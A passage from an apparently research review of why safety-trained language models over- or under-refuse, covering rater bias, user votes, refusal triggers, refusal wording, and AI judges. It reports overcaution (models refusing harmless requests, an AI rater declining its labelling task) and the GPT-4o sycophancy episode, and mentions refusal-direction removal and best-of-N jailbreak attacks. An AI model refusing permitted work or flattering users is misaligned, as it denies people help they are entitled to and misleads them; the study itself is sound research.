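- a redirection to a related, safer topic
- a refusal with a reason
- a flat refusal.

Participants preferred full answers whatever their motive. Partial compliance was the most acceptable alternative. It lowered ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The preprint of *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that the type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, compared with 0.04% for the user's motive.

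People with malicious motives also reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless motives. If real users behave this way, their feedback would penalize a model most for its correct refusals.

However, participants were only playing a part, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check how well they stayed in role. The researchers had also screened every response for harmful content, so a "malicious" user who got a full answer received an ordinary joke. The study shows that people prefer an answer when a request is ambiguous, but not that they would approve of a dangerous answer.

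Users' preferences also don't automatically reach the models. Zheng and colleagues tested five widely used reward models and GPT-4o as a judge. These models often gave partial compliance the lowest score of all the refusal strategies, and several ranked flat refusals first when the motive was malicious. On questions that sounded harmful, two of the reward models ranked full answers first regardless of motive. A developer could therefore train a model toward refusing or answering, depending on which reward model it picked.

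Users may prefer a wrong answer to none. In the experiments reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones and least satisfied with refusals. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction, but not enough to change that order. These results suggest that people can give a bad response a higher satisfaction rating than a refusal, though the experiments weren't directly about harmful requests.

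### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, users enter their own prompts and act as raters by voting for the better of two models' responses. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. He labeled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier that sorted the rest with about 88% accuracy.

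| Response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal for ethical reasons | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. Answers with a disclaimer did as well as ordinary ones, so users seemed to mind not getting what they had asked for rather than the ethical concern itself. They minded more when the model refused for ethical reasons than when it lacked some ability.

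These votes would have a large effect in training. If we ignore ties, ethical refusals lost more than six times as often as they won, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.8 points in the Bradley-Terry model. Even at β = 1, the weakest optimization pressure in the earlier examples, that gap would cut the odds of refusing to about a sixth.

But in the earlier notation, the gap equals b − D, the raters' bias toward refusing minus the real advantage of complying. The votes alone can't separate the two, so the gap doesn't measure a lean. Some of the refused prompts involved dark humor or cheating in video games, and a user who voted against those refusals may have been right. Pasch found that the penalty was smaller when a moderation tool had flagged the prompt as sensitive, so users did take some account of what they had asked for. It was also smaller for longer refusals and for those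 that engaged with the request. Showing that the voters lean permissive would require gold labels for which prompts deserved a refusal. AI judges would be a poor substitute for those labels, because Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that they rate ethical refusals more favorably than users do.

A refusal may also do badly for reasons unrelated to refusing, such as the kind of prompt or user involved. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tried to remove this problem using logs of real conversations. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the prompt's content and riskiness.

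In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other 6 showed no clear effect. For the model Koala-13b, adjustment shrank the gap from 21 points to 3, because people who enter risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the response. Pasch's vote counts aren't adjusted this way, so they may exaggerate how much users dislike refusals themselves.

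Continued use is also a poor sign of approval. When GPT-3.5 users in one dataset kept going after a refusal, 41% of their follow-ups were blank messages, which made the model generate a new reply that often contained the content it had just refused. Of the follow-ups with text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. A developer who rewarded the model for keeping such users in the conversation could mistakenly reward refusals.

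Users' dislike of refusals may also affect which models they choose. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) estimated from LMArena votes that proprietary models give better responses but refuse more, and that this lets weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. That gives a developer a commercial reason to accept a permissive lean, even if its raters have no such reason.

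### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. User feedback had contributed to this change in behavior. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI explained that it uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models. It said that in this update it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and not enough to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

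This is the clearest case of short-term approval leading a deployed model to behave in ways its developer didn't want. But the fault was seeking approval, which is different from refusing too little, since a model can flatter someone who has asked for nothing harmful and can give dangerous instructions without flattery. The two overlap when a user wants support for a harmful plan, because a model trained to please may encourage the plan when it should object. Given how users vote in Chatbot Arena, the same feedback could plausibly weaken refusals too, but this episode is not evidence that it did.

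### Permissive and cautious leans compared

The evidence that cautious training data produce over-refusal is stronger, mainly because Mu et al. and Chehbouni et al. counted refusals. However, neither team isolated the effect of the raters' lean.

Ali and colleagues varied the raters, so their design is better for studying the effect of raters' leanings, but they measured toxicity rather than refusals. The studies of users measured attitudes to refusals directly but didn't train a model on them. None of this work trained a model on labels from permissive raters and counted how many harmful requests it answered.

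Mu and colleagues' experiment with graders of different sizes can't fill this gap, because even the smallest grader made few permissive errors. The claim that a permissive lean causes under-refusal therefore rests mainly on the mathematics, which works the same way for a lean toward refusal. The best documented leans in both directions began with the developer's instructions.

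## How much over-refusal has causes other than the raters?

In several experiments from 2026, researchers fine-tuned models on correct examples, with no rater choosing between responses. The models still refused many harmless requests that looked suspicious, in one case nearly all of them. So over-refusal can happen without cautious raters. Nobody has published an experiment that changes only the raters' lean and counts refusals, so we don't know how much cautious raters add to over-refusal in a model trained on human ratings.

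### Harmless phrases that trigger refusals

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. For example, someone who asks how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents also mentions an office and asks for an explanation of the steps. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained to refuse such requests also learns to link these harmless parts, called refusal triggers, with refusing.

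To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt and keep everything else. The filing cabinet prompt became a question about retrieving documents legally and securely. They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which rarely refuses anything, on a mixture of harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with answers. Its refusal rate on the rewritten prompts rose from 4% before training to 71% afterwards. Refusals fell as GPT-4o made the rewrites less like the originals, but the model still refused 45% of the least similar ones.

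The researchers also looked at hidden states, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a prompt. They trained Llama 2 to refuse harmful prompts, then gave it harmless prompts from the Koala dialogue dataset. For each prompt, they found the 5 to 20 refusal triggers with the most similar hidden states. The prompts the model refused were closer to their matched triggers than the prompts it answered were.

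This evidence is weaker than it looks. By that point the model refused 95% of the triggers themselves, and the researchers measured similarity at the end of the prompt, in the later layers. Hidden states there probably reflect the response the model is about to give, so refused prompts might resemble one another regardless of why the model refused them.

The remedy is a better test. Xue and colleagues paired the harmful prompts with one of two sets of harmless prompts and helpful answers. One set had about 22,000 ordinary instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca, and the other had only 248 prompts based on the triggers. These are the results for the uncensored Llama 3, where the last column counts responses to harmful prompts that contained no refusal phrase:

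| Harmless training data | Refused, OR-Bench hard prompts | Refused, grade-school math | Answered, harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 16.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Generic | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| Matched to triggers | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

The matched data reduced over-refusal far more than the generic data did, but it also made the model somewhat less safe. According to the paper's text, refusals fell below their starting level, but for this model they stayed above it on all five tests of harmless prompts.

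The result with generic data is also suspiciously bad, since it is odd for a model to refuse math problems after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions. Lu and colleagues used a similar mix of Alpaca instructions and refusals, and their Llama 3 model answered 59% of the OR-Bench prompts. Something else in the training setup, such as the weight given to the refusals, may have made the generic data look worse than it is.

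A smaller comparison avoids this problem. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched prompts with looser rewrites of the same triggers, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55%, and to 60% with the loosest rewrites, compared with 57% for the generic data. So the harmless examples seem to help mainly when they closely resemble the harmful ones.

That would explain why Lu and colleagues had limited success when they added 250 suspicious-looking but harmless prompts from XSTest, with helpful answers, to their fine-tuning data. One model went from answering 34% of OR-Bench prompts to 53%, but the other two didn't improve. The added prompts made up only about 1% of the data, and they weren't based on the harmful prompts in the training set.

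Xue and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward and no raters. The model refused 98% of OR-Bench prompts after training with generic data and 57% with matched data.

### The wording of the refusal

A refusal usually has a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a rationale that explains the problem. *Refuse without Refusal*, which the section on cautious raters introduced, separated the two. Its researchers fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The requests stayed the same throughout, and another model edited the responses, changing as little else as possible. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

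| Response to harmful training requests | Answered, safe XSTest prompts | Answered, harmful prompts (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 2% |
| Rationale, then statement | 60% | 4% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 80% | 5% |

Dropping the statement nearly doubled the share of safe prompts the model answered. The small rise in harmful answers amounts to a few prompts, since MaliciousInstruct has only 100.

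The repeated opening seems to be as much of a problem as the refusal itself. When the researchers replaced the refusal statement with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered 44% of the safe prompts. With 15 different wordings of the refusal statement, it answered 55%. A fixed opening apparently gives the model an easy response to attach to superficial features of a request. To see which features mattered, the researchers removed words from safe XSTest prompts and measured how the model's uncertainty about its first word changed. A risky-sounding word mattered most in 48 of 79 prompts for the model trained on statements and rationales, and in none for the rationale-only model.

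They also trained models on data in which only responses to requests containing one keyword, such as "shoot", began with the statement. Each model answered fewer harmless requests containing its own keyword than the rationale-only model did. For "money", the rate fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% for models trained with the statement on other keywords. Each model's answer rate for its own keyword was about 6 to 17 percentage points lower than the rate for models trained on other keywords, in tests of 50 requests each.

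In OpenAI's experiment with human safety ratings, the written policy called for a brief apology in some refusals. Raters who followed such a policy perfectly would reward the kind of opening that caused trouble in these findings. A developer could replace those raters and still have the problem, because the fault would be in the policy.

### How learning to refuse one request affects another

Each training example changes the model's parameters, which also changes its responses to other requests. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, track this effect with a refusal margin, defined for a harmless request as

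m = log(probability of a refusal) − log(probability of a helpful answer)

A higher margin means that the model favors the refusal more. Let h be the average parameter update from harmful examples, r the update that would teach the model to refuse the harmless request, and a the update that would teach it to answer. For a small training step of size η,

change in m ≈ η(h · r − h · a)

where the dot product measures how far two updates point in the same direction. Training on harmful examples therefore pushes the model toward refusing the harmless request whenever h has more in common with r than with a.

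This formula is ordinary calculus and would hold for any model. In Llama 2 7B, the researchers found that h had more in common with r for harmless requests that looked harmful. Updates from harmful examples also resembled one another, so their effects accumulated, while updates from ordinary examples were more scattered. The researchers attribute the resemblance to how repetitive refusals are.

The formula covers only how harmful examples make the model more likely to refuse. If the training data also contain suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers, those examples reduce refusals, and the result depends on the balance between the two kinds of example.

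In their remedy, Chen and colleagues use 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 suspicious-looking but harmless requests, each with a correct response. They identify the ten main directions in the updates from the harmful examples, then remove those directions from the updates for the suspicious-looking requests. The full method also trains the model to represent harmful and suspicious-looking requests differently, but they tested this removal step separately. The table gives the share of OR-Bench hard prompts that each model answered.

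| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With projection only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 62% | 58% | 66% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26% | 66% | 72% | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20% | 59% | 70% | 73% |

The projection added 6 to 11 points and changed the safety scores by about a point or less. But for the two Llama models, ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples had already added about 40 points. Most of their improvement therefore came from training on suspicious-looking requests with good answers, as we would expect if a coverage gap caused the over-refusal. The projection doesn't change the harmful examples' updates, so it doesn't remove the push that the formula describes, and its success is only indirect evidence that this push causes over-refusal.

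Lu and colleagues concluded that the models they studied had learned during pretraining, before any safety training, to treat toxic prompts and prompts that only look toxic as similar. They estimated how strongly training on one prompt would affect the response to another, and found that this influence between the two groups was high from the start of safety fine-tuning and stayed high. When they first trained Llama 3 to separate the two groups internally and then applied the same safety fine-tuning, it answered 85% of OR-Bench prompts instead of 59%, while its safety score fell from 93% to 91%.

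Another method removes a "refusal direction" from a finished model's hidden states rather than removing directions from training updates, and earlier research had shown that it could suppress refusals. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) tried it on Llama 3.1 8B in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, and it reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones. The direction associated with mistaken refusals also varied between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Over-refusal in that model was therefore more than a general readiness to refuse that a developer could turn down.

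### What perfect raters would fix

Suppose a developer had raters with no lean at all. The accounts make different predictions about what would happen.

| Cause of over-refusal | With perfectly calibrated raters | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal triggers | Persists on harmless requests that share phrases with harmful training prompts | Answers to closely matched harmless prompts |
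| Stock wording | Persists while approved refusals begin the same way | Explanations or more varied wording |
| Overlapping updates | Persists on requests that the model treats much like harmful ones | Separating the two internally |
| Cautious lean | Disappears | Different raters or corrected labels |

A model's error rates alone can't identify the cause of its over-refusal. Triggers and overlapping updates lower the model's sensitivity, its ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, whereas a pure lean among raters shifts its criterion for refusing. But raters who react to alarming words also have low sensitivity, and a model could learn to react the same way.

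To separate the causes, researchers would need an experiment in which only the raters change. They would use a fixed set of prompts, each with a refusal and an answer of similar quality. Cautious, permissive and neutral pools of raters would judge the same pairs, and the researchers would train several copies of the same model on each pool's labels. Real pools differ in more than their lean, so it would help to also simulate pools by flipping gold labels in one direction or at random. Any over-refusal that remained in models trained on the gold labels would have to come from something other than the raters.

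The answer would also depend on which requests are tested. The harmless prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench all look suspicious, so refusal triggers should cause the most over-refusal there. The effect of cautious raters might be clearer on requests without alarming words, such as a detailed question about medication.

Even this experiment might not yield a single percentage for each cause, because their effects can compound. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request 10% of the time, and that triggers and a cautious lean would each multiply its odds of refusing by 4.5. Either alone would raise the refusal rate to 33%, an increase of 23 points. Together they would raise it to 69%, an increase of 59 points, and 13 of those points depend on both causes being present. To detect this interaction, the researchers would have to repeat the comparison between pools under different conditions, both with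 and without matched harmless data, and with both stock and varied refusals.

### The closest published tests

Lyu and Rahmani came closest, using an AI rater. They had Llama 3.3 70B label 443 pairs of responses in two ways. In one, it recorded facts about the prompt and responses, such as the topic and whether a response was a refusal, and fixed rules turned these into a preference. In the other, it judged each response directly. The two sets of labels differed on 93 pairs. The researchers then trained Gemma 4 12B with DPO on each set, using five random seeds.

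Before training, the model refused 45.2% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. It refused 40.5% after training on the rule-based labels and 45.6% after training on the direct judgments. With either set of labels, it refused about 85% of toxic prompts. Changing only the labels can therefore change over-refusal without a detectable change in safety.

However, the more permissive labels led to more over-refusal, the opposite of what a simple lean would predict. The rules labeled the refusal as better in 84 pairs, and the direct judge did so in only 11. Perhaps the rule-based labels helped the model learn when to refuse, because they contained more examples of refusals ranked above harmful answers. That still wouldn't explain why labels that nearly always ranked answers above refusals didn't reduce refusals of harmless requests.

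The result may also not generalize, because the comparison covers one model and uses only pairs selected from those the rule-based method could label. Lyu and Rahmani call it exploratory. Without gold labels, we also can't tell which set leaned relative to a correct standard.

Other studies are missing a larger part of the test. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on different groups' ratings but measured toxicity and emotional awareness instead of refusals. Oesterling and colleagues used different groups' labels to fit rule lists that predict how each group would rate a conversation, but didn't train a chatbot on the labels. OpenAI's graders of different sizes differed in accuracy as well as lean, and its failed run with human ratings had a coverage gap.

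Preference training may add over-refusal or limit it. Reinforcement learning on human data more than doubled over-refusal in OpenAI's smaller model. But *Command A* (2025), the technical report for a model from the company Cohere, describes preference training as crucial in limiting over-refusal. Cohere used that stage mainly to reinforce helpfulness and, for safety, relied more on having the model imitate example responses. An experiment on raters should therefore count refusals after each stage of training.

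Anyone measuring over-refusal should also check that the responses they count as refusals are refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that three people reviewed 500 responses that an AI judge had labeled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 27.2% of them. Correcting such errors across 26 models reduced the paper's average estimate of the points lost to safety training only from 7.3 to 6.2, but for one small model the estimate fell from 20.5 to 1.9. Some models give long, hedged answers that a judge can mistake for refusals, so one model could seem more cautious than another only because of its style.

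### Could the same causes produce under-refusal?

Remedies for over-refusal may also make a model answer more harmful requests. In Xue and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, replacing generic data with matched data raised the share of harmful SORRY-Bench prompts that the model answered from 8% to 25%. The matched examples taught the model to answer requests that closely resembled harmful ones, and some of that willingness may have carried over to requests that were actually harmful. Those figures probably overstate the danger, because the researchers counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, since a response can be safe without being a refusal.

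Changing the wording of refusals carried less risk. On four benchmarks of adversarial prompts, the rationale-only models in *Refuse without Refusal* gave harmful answers about as often as models trained with the refusal statement. The average rates were 20% versus 21% for Llama and 15% versus 16% for Mistral.

Under Chen and colleagues' formula, ordinary training can also weaken refusals. This happens when learning to answer ordinary requests has more in common with learning to answer a harmful request than with learning to refuse it. But in their measurements, updates from ordinary examples were scattered and had little in common with those from harmful ones. If other models behave the same way, safety training would affect responses to harmless requests more readily than ordinary training would affect responses to harmful ones.

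## Do AI raters lean too?

AI raters also lean toward refusing or permitting, and the direction depends on the model and the task. In the most direct comparison on refusals, two AI judges rated refusals made for ethical reasons more favorably than human users did. When AI judges decide whether content is harmful, they flag some harmless content and miss some harmful content.

Developers began replacing human raters with models because the two often agree. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts matched one another. Models are also cheap. Kireyev paid about $0.30 to check 1,000 conversations for refusals. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), Alloula, Licini and colleagues call AI judges the primary way to evaluate safety at scale.

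### One judge behind every label

Suppose 30% of the people in a rater pool flag any mention of drugs. If five of them judge each item and the majority decides, this habit determines the label for about 16% of the items that mention drugs. If a single model with the same habit labels everything, it flags all of those items. Asking the model five times doesn't help, and a larger dataset only teaches the reward model the habit more precisely.

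An AI judge can be very consistent and still lean. Lyu and Rahmani cite a 2026 study by Norman and colleagues in which two commercially deployed judges gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again (reliability above 0.95), despite a severe bias related to the order of the responses. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the safety of prompts and reported a reliability of 0.87 for GPT-4o. They used no human labels, so that figure can't show whether GPT-4o was too strict or too lenient.

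Combining several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems for detecting hate speech and found that the verdict depended heavily on which system they used. But according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool both flagged slurs even in positive sentences, such as one calling everyone in a group great people. Other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. If Claude and the Mistral tool were combined with one of those systems in a majority vote, they would outvote it on such sentences.

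### The same refusals, judged by users and by models

Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge Chatbot Arena comparisons that users had voted on. Ethical refusals won 8% of the time when users judged, 31% when GPT-4o did and 27% when Llama did. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the two models declared far fewer ties than users did, which raised the win rate of every kind of response. The table leaves out ties.

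| Response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Refusal for ethical reasons | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The gap remains, and it is mostly specific to ethical refusals. Users chose these less often than technical refusals, while both models chose them more often. The pattern held when Pasch controlled for the response's length, its similarity to the prompt and the type of competing response. With these controls, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20, 20 and 29 points, respectively.

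From votes, we can estimate only b − D, the bias toward refusing minus the real advantage of complying. But users and AI raters judged the same pairs, so D is the same for both and cancels when we subtract the users' b − D from an AI rater's. GPT-4o's bias toward ethical refusals was about 1.4 points higher than users' on the Bradley-Terry scale, and Llama's was about 1.1 points higher. For a model that starts out refusing such prompts 10% of the time, the simple formula with β = 1 gives a final refusal rate of 1.7% with users' votes and 6.4% with GPT-4o's.

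So even GPT-4o's votes would reduce refusals here, but by much less. Pasch suggests that the models treat an ethical refusal as a sign of responsible behavior because their own training rewarded it. But the users also had a stake in the answer that the models lacked, since they had asked for something and not received it. Without gold labels, we can't tell whether the gap comes from cautious models, permissive users or both.

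### Do safety judges err toward "unsafe"?

Some AI judges lean too. In OpenAI's experiment, smaller graders made most of their mistakes on harmless prompts, and the models trained with them refused more. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on 6,442 human-verified samples from adversarial attacks, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their false "harmful" verdicts made some attacks look more successful than they were.

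One reason is that some attacks give the judge many chances to make a mistake. A best-of-N attack tries many variations of a prompt and succeeds if any of the responses is harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, independently each time, 50 harmless responses will produce at least one false success 92% of the time. This inflates the attack's measured success rate even if the judge misses harmful responses just as often as it flags harmless ones, so an inflated rate isn't evidence that the judge leans cautious.

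AI raters also make permissive mistakes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request in Telugu for tactics to run a deepfake advertisement featuring a brand's spokesperson without permission. One model listed the steps and added a short section on ethics, and the AI judge accepted the response because of that section.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that disagreement between judges varied with the criterion and the kind of harm. A judge's lean measured on one set of material may therefore not apply to another.

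### Can instructions fix a judge's lean?

Telling an AI judge which standard to apply may not correct its lean. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges, both general models and models built for safety, by giving them new context or a different definition of safety. The judges could use new information, but they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with how they already judged safety. So if a developer changes its written policy, such a judge can be too strict or too permissive under the new policy.

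Asking the judge to answer as a member of a particular group might also make up for a narrow rater pool. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models. The models rated how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were on five-point scales, first without a profile and then with one such as "Woman" or "Black". The researchers measured how far the probabilities a model gave to the five ratings were from the ratings of real people in that group.

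Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated people best. Adding a profile brought base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, closer to every group on average. It often made the match worse for instruction-tuned models, which developers normally use as judges, especially on offensiveness. The next table shows the offensiveness results, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

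| Profile | Group's real difference from the overall average | Shift in instruction-tuned judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women's ratings were almost the same as the overall average, but the "Woman" profile made the judges noticeably stricter. With the "Black" profile, the judges exaggerated a real difference by about half. On average, the profiles raised the ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this shift as upward whatever the group, but the "White" and "Man" profiles lowered the ratings slightly.

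Across all judges and profiles, the more a profile raised the offensiveness ratings, the worse the judge matched the intended group (r = −0.93). For politeness, larger increases went with better matches (r = 0.75), because the judges had initially rated the texts as much less polite than people did, and raising the ratings corrected that error. So the profiles mostly shifted ratings up or down overall, and whether this improved the match depended on the judge's initial ratings.

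This study used emails and social media posts, not refusals. A judge that finds more content offensive would probably also prefer refusals more often, but the researchers didn't test this. A developer who used a "Woman" profile to represent women could get ratings with a cautious lean that real women don't have.

### Rules instead of verdicts

Lyu and Rahmani leave less of the decision to the model. The rule-based labels in their experiment came from a method called Symbolic Preference Labeling.

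Llama 3.3 70B first reads the request alone and fills in six attributes. These are its topic, whether the user frames it as study, history or fiction, whether it asks how to do something and whether it asks for explicit steps. Four more attributes describe each response, such as whether it is mainly a refusal and whether it contains useful information. Eight rules then assign a verdict, mostly as follows:

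| Request | If the response refuses | If it gives a real answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday topic | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, asks for a method or steps | Justified refusal | Harmful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, framed as study, history or fiction, no method or steps | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, no such framing, no method or steps | No verdict | No verdict |

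Under the remaining two rules, responses that neither refuse nor say anything useful count as partial compliance, and certain refusals about self-harm that point to sources of help count as justified. Verdicts rank from helpful compliance at the top to harmful compliance at the bottom, and the response with the higher-ranked verdict is preferred.

In one pair, the user asked for examples of boring and entertaining lawyer advertising. One response discussed some, and the other declined to analyze advertising for legal services. The topic was marked as everyday, so the first response counted as helpful compliance and won over the second, which counted as an unjustified refusal. Someone who disagrees can see whether the problem is the topic label, a rule or the ranking.

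### Where the lean is

The ranking leans cautious because it places an unjustified refusal above harmful compliance. This didn't affect any of the training labels, because the two verdicts can't occur in the same pair. Under the rules, a refusal is unjustified only if the request is acceptable, and an answer is harmful only if the request is unacceptable, and both responses in a pair are judged on the same reading of the request.

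The choice did matter in an earlier version, in which the model reread the request alongside each response. In 291 of 481 pairs, it described the same request differently depending on the response. In 104 of a larger set of 1,247 pairs, the model labeled one response an unjustified refusal and the other harmful compliance, in effect treating the request as acceptable when it saw the refusal and as harmful when it saw the answer. The ranking favored the refusal in all 104. In another 137 pairs, the model labeled one response helpful compliance and the other a justified refusal, and the ranking favored the answer.

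When each request gets a single reading, the lean comes from the rules and the attributes. The rules call for refusing any request for a method on a sensitive topic. A user who asks how to dispose of leftover painkillers safely is asking for a method, and drugs are a sensitive topic, so a refusal would be justified and a useful answer would count as harmful. A factual question about a drug's strength might get no verdict, which would create a coverage gap.

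Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's attributes with the most common answers of six people on 200 prompts. The model marked 73 requests as asking for explicit steps, while the people marked 30, a mistake that pushes toward refusing. It also marked 64 as framed for learning, while the people marked 29, which pushes toward answering. The first mistake probably had little effect on training. Removing the mark would reverse only two of the 109 training labels whose requests the model had marked as asking for steps, mainly because most of those requests also asked for a method.

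The model gave no usable output for eight of the 200 prompts, all eight of them harmful requests about self-harm. Its task was only to describe the request, but it declined to provide self-harm content and encouraged the user to seek help. None of the prompts used for training failed this way. In another dataset, though, an AI rater's refusals could remove the examples that a model trained on the data most needs to learn when to refuse.

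### What the labels did in training

The final dataset had 465 pairs. In 375, the label favored an answer over an unjustified refusal, and in the other 90 it favored a justified refusal over a harmful answer. Lyu and Rahmani used DPO to train Gemma 4 12B on these labels, and also on labels from the earlier version, which differed on 65 pairs.

| Labels | Refused, OR-Bench hard prompts | Refused, OR-Bench toxic prompts |
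|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Request read again with each response | 43.8% | 84.7% |
| Request read once | 40.8% | 85.0% |

After the switch to reading each request once, over-refusal fell by 3 points, with no detectable change on toxic prompts. The new version also changed the instructions for describing requests, so the single reading may not explain the whole difference. Refusals of toxic prompts were about a point lower than in the untrained model, so the training made the model slightly more willing to answer in general.

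When the same Llama model judged responses directly, it called the answer helpful and the refusal justified in 295 of 443 pairs. This resembles Pasch's finding that AI judges are lenient toward refusals. But helpful compliance ranks above a justified refusal, so the label still favored the answer in those pairs. Since DPO uses only which response won, a judge's leniency toward refusals may not appear in the labels used for training.

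Anyone with the stored attributes and the rules can reproduce all 465 labels, but if the model misread a request, they will reproduce the mistake. When Lyu and Rahmani took the request attributes from each of two other models instead, 409 and 396 of the 465 labels stayed the same. On a separate set of 2,572 prompts, Llama marked 1,382 as framed for learning, while the two other models marked 771 and 276. The study didn't compare the response attributes with human judgments or test whether people find errors more easily with these records. It also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so it can't show that the extra answers were helpful or that the answers to toxic prompts were harmful.

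### Mistakes in counting refusals

A judge that only has to label responses as refusals or answers can also distort the measurements. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026), cited earlier as *The Alignment Veto*, tested 26 models with survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. The judge, a small model called Gemma 3 4B, mistook answers for refusals in 27.2% of a sample of 500.

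The researchers also wrote rules to find such mistakes automatically. On the sample, people confirmed 89% of the mistakes that the rules identified and never disputed a response that the rules classified as a clear refusal. When the researchers applied the rules to all 218,901 responses that the judge had labeled as refusals, the rules flagged 36.5% as probably not refusals, compared with 27.6% of the sample. That gap is too large to be due to chance in a simple random sample, so the 500 sampled responses may not represent the whole set.

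Many of the judge's mistakes involved hedged answers, such as a model saying it had no data and then estimating "3", or declining to give a personal opinion and then offering a number as an illustration. The effect was concentrated in two models that wrote long, hedged responses, FANAR-1.9B and Aya-Expanse-8B. For Aya, correcting the labels reduced the gap in refusal rates between sensitive and harmless questions from 27.3 to 11.6 percentage points. For several other models, the gap widened slightly because the judge had also missed some refusals.

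Refusals are easier to detect when a model either does the task or doesn't. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three AI judges checked whether models had refused to translate or summarize text. They agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of about 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed less on whether a response contained a disclaimer, with a kappa of 0.75 to 0.80. Classifying the type of refusal is also harder than detecting one. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports moderate to high agreement between GPT-5.5 and human labels on 100 examples.

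In ordinary conversations, the two models that Kireyev used to detect refusals agreed on 89% of first replies. The 11% disagreement is larger than many of the effects researchers look for, such as the 4-point fall in over-refusal in Lyu and Rahmani's experiment. A detector's mistakes mostly cancel out when researchers compare a model before and after training, as long as the detector makes the same mistakes both times. But training can also make the model hedge more, and then the mistakes don't cancel out and a change in style can look like a change in how often the model refuses.

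## What does each kind of error cost, and who pays?

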